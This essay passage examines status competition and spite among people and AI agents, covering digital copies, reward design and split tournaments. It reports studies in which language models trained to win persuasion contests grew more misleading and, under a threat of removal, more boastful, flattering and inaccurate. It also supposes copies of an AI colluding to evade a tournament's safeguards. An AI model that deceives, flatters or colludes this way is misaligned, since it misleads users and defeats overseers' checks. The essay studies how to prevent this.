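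Some well-known findings about power have failed such tests. In a 2010 experiment with 42 people, holding an expansive pose appeared to raise testosterone and make people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people and found neither effect. The trial with 1,000 men found no sign that a single dose of testosterone made them more competitive, although Maner and Case describe the hormone as part of the physiological basis of dominance.

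### What separates productive contests from harmful ones?

The most important condition is probably whether rivals can hurt one another. Runners have few ways to slow a rival down, so the obvious way to win is to run faster, whereas soccer players can also foul. Charness and colleagues provide the best test, because they kept the task, pay and rankings the same and added only the option to lower other people's scores.

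Accurate measurement helps, partly because it gives rivals less to distort. The students stuffing envelopes worked harder for the bonus when an impartial supervisor judged their output. But sabotage still did damage in the French experiment, where a computer counted every answer. Measurement can also draw effort away from useful work that nobody counts, such as helping a colleague.

Leaders in these experiments behaved better when they couldn't lose their position, but permanent security would also protect bad leaders and leave everyone else with no way to rise. Grafen's desperado effect suggests that animals with no prospects have little to lose by fighting. As a compromise, Maner suggests in Kellogg Insight that leaders get two or three secure years, followed by a period when the organization can replace them, but this wasn't tested in the experiments.

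If rank depends on esteem that others can freely withhold, a leader has a reason to be useful to them. This incentive works best when people can see the results of the leader's decisions. If they can see only whether a decision is pleasant, the leader may do better by pandering.

Another way to gain status might have helped Barankay's discouraged salespeople. But none of these experiments let people choose between ways to gain status, so there is much less evidence for this condition than for the others.

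An outside rival can unite a group, but it may just move the conflict elsewhere. Maner's shorter review, also called *Dominance and Prestige*, notes that people prefer dominant leaders during conflict between groups. So the threat that stops a leader from undermining subordinates may also help a more coercive leader gain power.

Several of these conditions arise from the situation, so they could also affect minds very different from ours. Any agent that wants a prize has a reason to sabotage its rivals if sabotage is easy and effective, whether or not it feels envy. It also has a reason to work less if others can take away its lead, because the same amount of work then adds less to its chance of winning. An insecure leader can see a talented subordinate as a threat without any human emotion, as long as it values its position more than whatever the group would gain.

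Other effects seem to depend on human feelings. The word "sabotage" probably deterred people by making them feel ashamed. Charness and colleagues found that students were less likely to sabotage someone from their own school, which suggests a loyalty that another kind of mind might lack. An outside rival would unite agents without such loyalty only if each stood to gain from the group's success, and esteem can restrain only agents that want it.

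The benefits of ranking without a prize depend most clearly on a status motive. The French students worked 25 percent harder when they could see their rank, even though it didn't affect their pay. An agent that cared only about pay would have taken its euro and read the magazines instead of working, whether or not it could see its rank.

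## What would make status competition among AIs milder or worse?

The people in those experiments each had one body, thought about as fast as their rivals and could only guess what a rival was able to do. None of this has to be true of digital minds, because their owners could copy them, speed them up, edit them and look inside them.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of a world of "ems", which are emulations of particular human brains. It uses standard economics and social science to predict how they would live. Ems would have human ambition from the start, so the book can't be used to judge whether a brain-inspired AI would want status. It is more useful for considering how digital life would affect a status motive that already exists. Its forecasts can't be checked yet, and they assume competitive markets with little regulation.

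### Buying speed

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so the money that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could run 1,000 ems at human speed. He thinks speeds would cluster at levels about eight times apart, and that these levels would become social classes. Faster ems would tend to be the bosses. They would also hear news first and coordinate more easily in a dispute with slower ems.

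Competition for speed would be partly positional. If every manager pays eight times as much to move up a speed level, their ranks don't change. But they also finish their work eight times sooner, so they get some benefit from the money, whereas money spent on status symbols would be entirely wasted. A designer could prevent this competition by giving every agent in a group the same speed, but an agent that wanted rank would look for another way to gain it.

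A mark of rank stops being good evidence of ability when anyone with money can buy it. Hanson predicts that ems would show off by talking cleverly rather than quickly, because money can buy speed. He expects ems to show off less than people do overall, partly because they would know more about one another.

### Inspection in place of display

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explains why better information could make display unnecessary. A peacock's tail is convincing because a weak bird couldn't grow one. Such displays are useful when the quality behind them is hard to observe. Digital minds could instead hire an auditor to inspect them directly, much as lenders rely on bank statements more than on a customer's Rolex.

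Suppose a skilled agent can earn 10 points in a job and an unskilled one 4. Each unit of display uses up 1 of the skilled agent's points or 2 of the unskilled agent's. An unskilled agent would gain 6 points by passing as skilled, so the skilled agent needs 3 units of display to make imitation unprofitable, which leaves it with 7 points. If the skilled agent could prove its skill through an audit that uses up 0.5 points instead, it would keep 9.5.

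Bostrom worries that audits could replace humor, music and play, which some hope would survive among digital minds because they advertise ability. But audits could also improve status competition by replacing displays that are pure waste. His example is the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where competing chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

But audits only make rank easier to prove. An agent with a certified score of 91 still ranks below one with 92, and may work for hours to reach 93. Whether that effort helps anyone depends on what the score measures.

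Inspection could also make spite more profitable. A spiteful agent in Chicken does better than others only when its opponents recognize it and yield, and rivals that could read each other's motives would recognize it more often. If opponents recognize it in half of its meetings and play the usual mix in the rest, it averages about 2.1 points per round. However, developers could use inspection to find spite and remove it, so it might be safer to let developers, but not rivals, inspect an agent's motives.

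### Rank among copies

At the moment of copying, two copies have the same skills and strength, so neither can teach the other anything or has a better chance of winning a fight. Any rank between them has to come from a convention, and they may need one. If identical minds in identical situations make the same choice, two copies playing Chicken will either both yield and get nothing or both fight and lose 10 points each. They would avoid this problem by using serial numbers to take turns. If the copy with the lower number fights on odd days and yields on even days, while the other does the reverse, each averages 1.5 points per round.

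Copies of an AI diverge as they have different experiences. They have little reason to compete if they all value the group's total reward, but if each values only its own, they are very close rivals because they want the same jobs and have the same qualifications. Samuelson's theory suggests that comparing themselves with each other would also be especially informative, since one copy's success is excellent evidence of what another could achieve.

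Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects them to trust each other more than identical twins do. But he also expects clans to stop their members from arguing or competing, and to allow only one member in each social setting. These precautions suggest that copies could easily become rivals. Hanson expects clans to compete with one another too. He predicts that the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages and discriminate against less common ones. Clans would also pay for young members to do impressive things that many older copies could brag about.

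Copying could weaken prestige as well. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, people defer to experts because learning from them requires spending time with them. An AI might load a copy of the expert instead, and would then have no reason to defer. Experts and their owners would therefore want to keep the experts' files private. Most of Hanson's ems fear "mind-theft", and as long as they can prevent it, others still have to offer them something in return for what they know.

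Backups could make fights more common by making injuries less harmful. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize worth 4 points, hawks make up 40 percent of the population when an injured player loses 10 points. If backups reduce that loss to 5, the share of hawks rises to 80 percent, fights become four times as common, and the average payoff drops from 1.2 to 0.4. The population is better off than it was without backups only if they reduce the loss from an injury to less than 1.6.

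### Would agents compete to be copied?

Bostrom points out that digital minds could reproduce almost instantly and that their copies wouldn't need time to grow up. Their population could double in days or less, much faster than the economy could grow. Each new copy would then take hardware that another mind could have used, and the traits that got minds copied would spread.

Agents could have those traits without wanting to be copied. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, but most men don't, because few people have a strong desire for reproductive success in the abstract. Similarly, an agent that gets copied when customers like its work might want only to please customers.

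AIs seem more likely than people to develop a direct desire for copies of themselves, because AIs could get much faster feedback. An agent could find out within a day that its owner had made 40 copies of it. If seeing that number was regularly followed by other rewards, the agent could learn to value the number itself. Hiding the number would make this kind of learning harder, but it wouldn't stop selection for traits that lead to more copying.

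Who decides which minds to copy also matters. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objects that humans would at first control which brains they copied and how the copies lived. He expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves with little human personality. Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from it. If Caplan is right, owners might prefer docile minds, and a strong desire for rank could become rarer with each round of copying. But owners who wanted tough negotiators might select for ambition.

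### Leaving out hostile rewards

Designers could try to change what agents want, change which behavior benefits them, or only restrain their behavior. Byrnes proposes changing what they want by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". An enemy's scowl that would have brought a reward of 0.4 would then bring a penalty of 0.4. The AI would keep the rewards for sympathy and approval but could never enjoy an enemy's suffering. Byrnes doesn't think this would leave it helpless against bullies, because sympathy for their victims could still lead it to plan how to stop them.

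Sympathy can also prevent sabotage that isn't motivated by spite. Suppose sabotaging a rival takes an agent 1 point of effort, gains it 2 points, and makes the rival lose 3. If the agent cares only about its own score, it gains 1 point overall. If it also counts half of the rival's loss as its own, it ends up 0.5 points worse off and has no reason to sabotage the rival.

Byrnes has worried that leaving out an emotion could make an AI worse at understanding other people. In his account, people register someone else's feelings using predictors trained on their own feelings. An AI that had never felt spite could still learn about it from books, but it might not be able to connect that knowledge to its social rewards, so it could react wrongly to spiteful people. In 2025 he thought an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. By 2026 he thought designers could and should leave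 it out, though he still saw the problem as unsolved. Programmers might solve it by finding the AI's concept of spite inside its network and connecting it to the reward function themselves.

Byrnes's proposal could remove spite, but it would leave the desire for prestige, which comes from Approval Reward. If everyone were set to "friend", the AI might even want a swindler's approval. Byrnes therefore also considers what the AI would take pride in. In one example, Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he could love wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and then take pride in being like them.

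Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI, starting with a built-in dislike of confusion that he thinks could grow into pride in being honest and clear. An AI that started from wanting particular people's approval would be more likely to learn only to seem honest. He is still unsure how the second route works in people, so this is a research idea and not yet a design.

### Is a less spiteful agent easier to exploit?

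Macé and colleagues accept that an AI without spite might get worse deals. In the earlier dispute over resources worth 100, for example, suppose an opponent knows which kind of agent it faces and can make only one offer. It could offer 31 to an ordinary agent, which accepts anything above 30, and 44 to a spiteful one, which accepts only more than about 43. An agent that lost its spite would then get 13 points less.

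If the opponent can't tell whether an agent is spiteful, an agent without spite may no longer lose out. An opponent that offers 44 keeps 56 for certain. If it offers 31, it keeps 69 when the agent accepts but expects only 30 when the agent fights, so the lower offer is better only if it thinks the chance of spite is below one in three. As long as enough other agents are spiteful, an agent without spite can benefit from their reputation.

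That protection is weaker if rivals can inspect each other, or if developers announce that they have removed spite. But Macé and colleagues expect removing spite to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the right goals. In that case, the AI that gets the worse deal doesn't share our values, so the loss matters less to us.

An agent could refuse unfair offers without being spiteful, because refusing can discourage future ones. Developers would want to keep this ability. Macé and colleagues say researchers still need good tests to distinguish useful punishment from harm for its own sake.

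### Changing what training rewards

Most of the other proposals aim to prevent spite from developing by changing the incentives during training. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others and select them on absolute rather than relative performance. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, where a reputation for aggression is an advantage. They could also filter out examples of people taking pointless revenge from the training data.

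Selecting agents on absolute performance is hard when places are limited. If a developer keeps the top 10 of 100 agents, an agent can gain a place by making another one fail, even if each of them takes a fixed exam. Keeping every agent that scores above 80 avoids this. But if 30 agents pass and there is room for only 10, the developer has to choose among them. Drawing lots would remove most of the incentive for sabotage, though making one rival fail would still raise an agent's chances from 10 in 30 to 10 in 29.

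Absolute scores don't help in a zero-sum game, because an agent can raise its own score only by lowering its opponent's, which is a good reason to replace such games as well. Macé and colleagues would keep these games where a safety method depends on them, as in debate, where AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. They also want evidence that the changes don't make AIs much less capable.

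It is uncertain whether better incentives in training would produce lasting motives. Removing zero-sum games early could have a large effect if early tendencies settle into permanent goals, but the final scoring rule matters more if early training has little lasting effect. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their early preferences, but they were much simpler than the AIs discussed here.

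*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested selection by relative success. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches for the same product, simulated customers chose between them, and training reinforced the winning pitch. The study did the same with campaign messages and social media posts. Across both models, two training methods and five measures of misleading or harmful content, the rate was higher than before this training in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, with one method, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43 percent of pitches after training, up from 0.91 percent, and its sales hardly changed.

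The experiment doesn't show that relative selection caused the exaggerations. A model couldn't sabotage a competing pitch, and there was no comparison with models trained on a fixed standard. Customers might have rewarded the same exaggerations if they had rated each pitch separately. The more likely cause is that training rewarded persuasion without checking whether the claims were true.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift toward deception in agents optimized only to win. Agents guided toward honesty could still win, but they needed more complex rhetoric, and a reward for victory alone did nothing to discourage deception.

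### A tournament in two halves

Developers who need a ranking can still remove much of the reason for AIs to harm opponents. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld discusses tournaments where people submit strategies for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Usually every strategy plays every other, and the organizers reward those with the highest total scores. A strategy can then gain by lowering an opponent's score, even if this slightly lowers its own.

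Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants at random into groups A and B. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organizers rank it only within its own group. Suppose strategy A1 can give up 1 point to take 100 from B1. For simplicity, the scores in this example are the same under both systems:

| | Score before | Score after | Rank in a single list | Rank within own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
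| **A2** | 320 | 320 | 1st, stays 1st | 1st, stays 1st |
| **B1** | 310 | 210 | 2nd, falls to 4th | 1st, falls to 2nd |
| **A1** | 300 | 299 | 3rd, rises to 2nd | 2nd, stays 2nd |
| **B2** | 280 | 280 | 4th, rises to 3rd | 2nd, rises to 1st |

A1 gains a place by harming B1 in a single list, but in the split tournament doing so loses it a point and gains it nothing, because its only rival is A2, which it never plays. Peer review can use the same idea by not asking researchers to review papers that compete with their own. Carpenter's students might have counted envelopes more honestly if they had assessed a group competing for a different bonus.

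However, the split makes the ranking less reliable. With 40 entrants, each strategy meets 20 opponents (Oesterheld says 19) instead of 39. If its score varies by about 10 points from one opponent to another, the typical error in its average rises from 1.6 points to 2.2. With 400 entrants, the error rises only from 0.5 to 0.7. But the split is also less useful in a large field, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival.

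Outsiders could also undo the split by combining the two rankings. If people admired the overall winner, entrants would again have a reason to harm their opponents. The organizers could publish only the ranks within each group, but then nobody would know how close second place was to first. Publishing only ranks could also encourage gambling, which is already a problem when only the top places count. A strategy that scores 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise may win more often than one that reliably scores 90.

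Agents that can communicate might get around the split in another way. In the example, A1's attack moves B2 into first place. B2 could harm A2 in return, and both A1 and B2 would then come first in their groups. Independent programs are unlikely to arrange this, but copies of the same AI might. Agents that share an environment could also harm rivals in their own group outside the official matches, for example by using up a shared resource.

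A developer who trains 100 agents in pairs could split them into two halves, pair each agent with one from the other half, and keep the best 25 from each half. This is a clear improvement on keeping the winner of each pair, because an agent can no longer improve its chance of being kept just by lowering its opponent's score. The split doesn't remove the motive, so an agent that enjoyed harming others would still do it. But if each attack lost it points and brought no advantage, selection would gradually remove such agents. The split wouldn't help in a zero-sum game, because taking points from an opponent would still raise the agent's own score.

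### Restraining behavior with a judge

Some measures may improve agents' behavior without removing the pressure to compete. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to write persuasive essays in a group. In one version, they told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model scored the essays for boasting, inflammatory language, aggression and flattery. The threat raised the average score for these behaviors from 0.27 to 1.18 and reduced factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26.

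A fair judge that commented on each round lowered the behavior score to 0.71 and raised factual accuracy to 0.36. But the agents still showed the same pattern, with boasting the most common behavior, so the judge seems to have restrained their rivalry without removing its cause. Taking away the threat of removal would have worked better, since agents that didn't face it scored only 0.27. Because the agents were language models, they may have been imitating human contestants rather than trying to avoid removal.

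On a search task with definite answers, the judge lowered the behavior score from 0.19 to 0.08, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 20 to 10 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses needed to find a difficult answer. They also tried a biased judge, which praised some agents and criticized others regardless of what they wrote, and the agents responded with more flattery.
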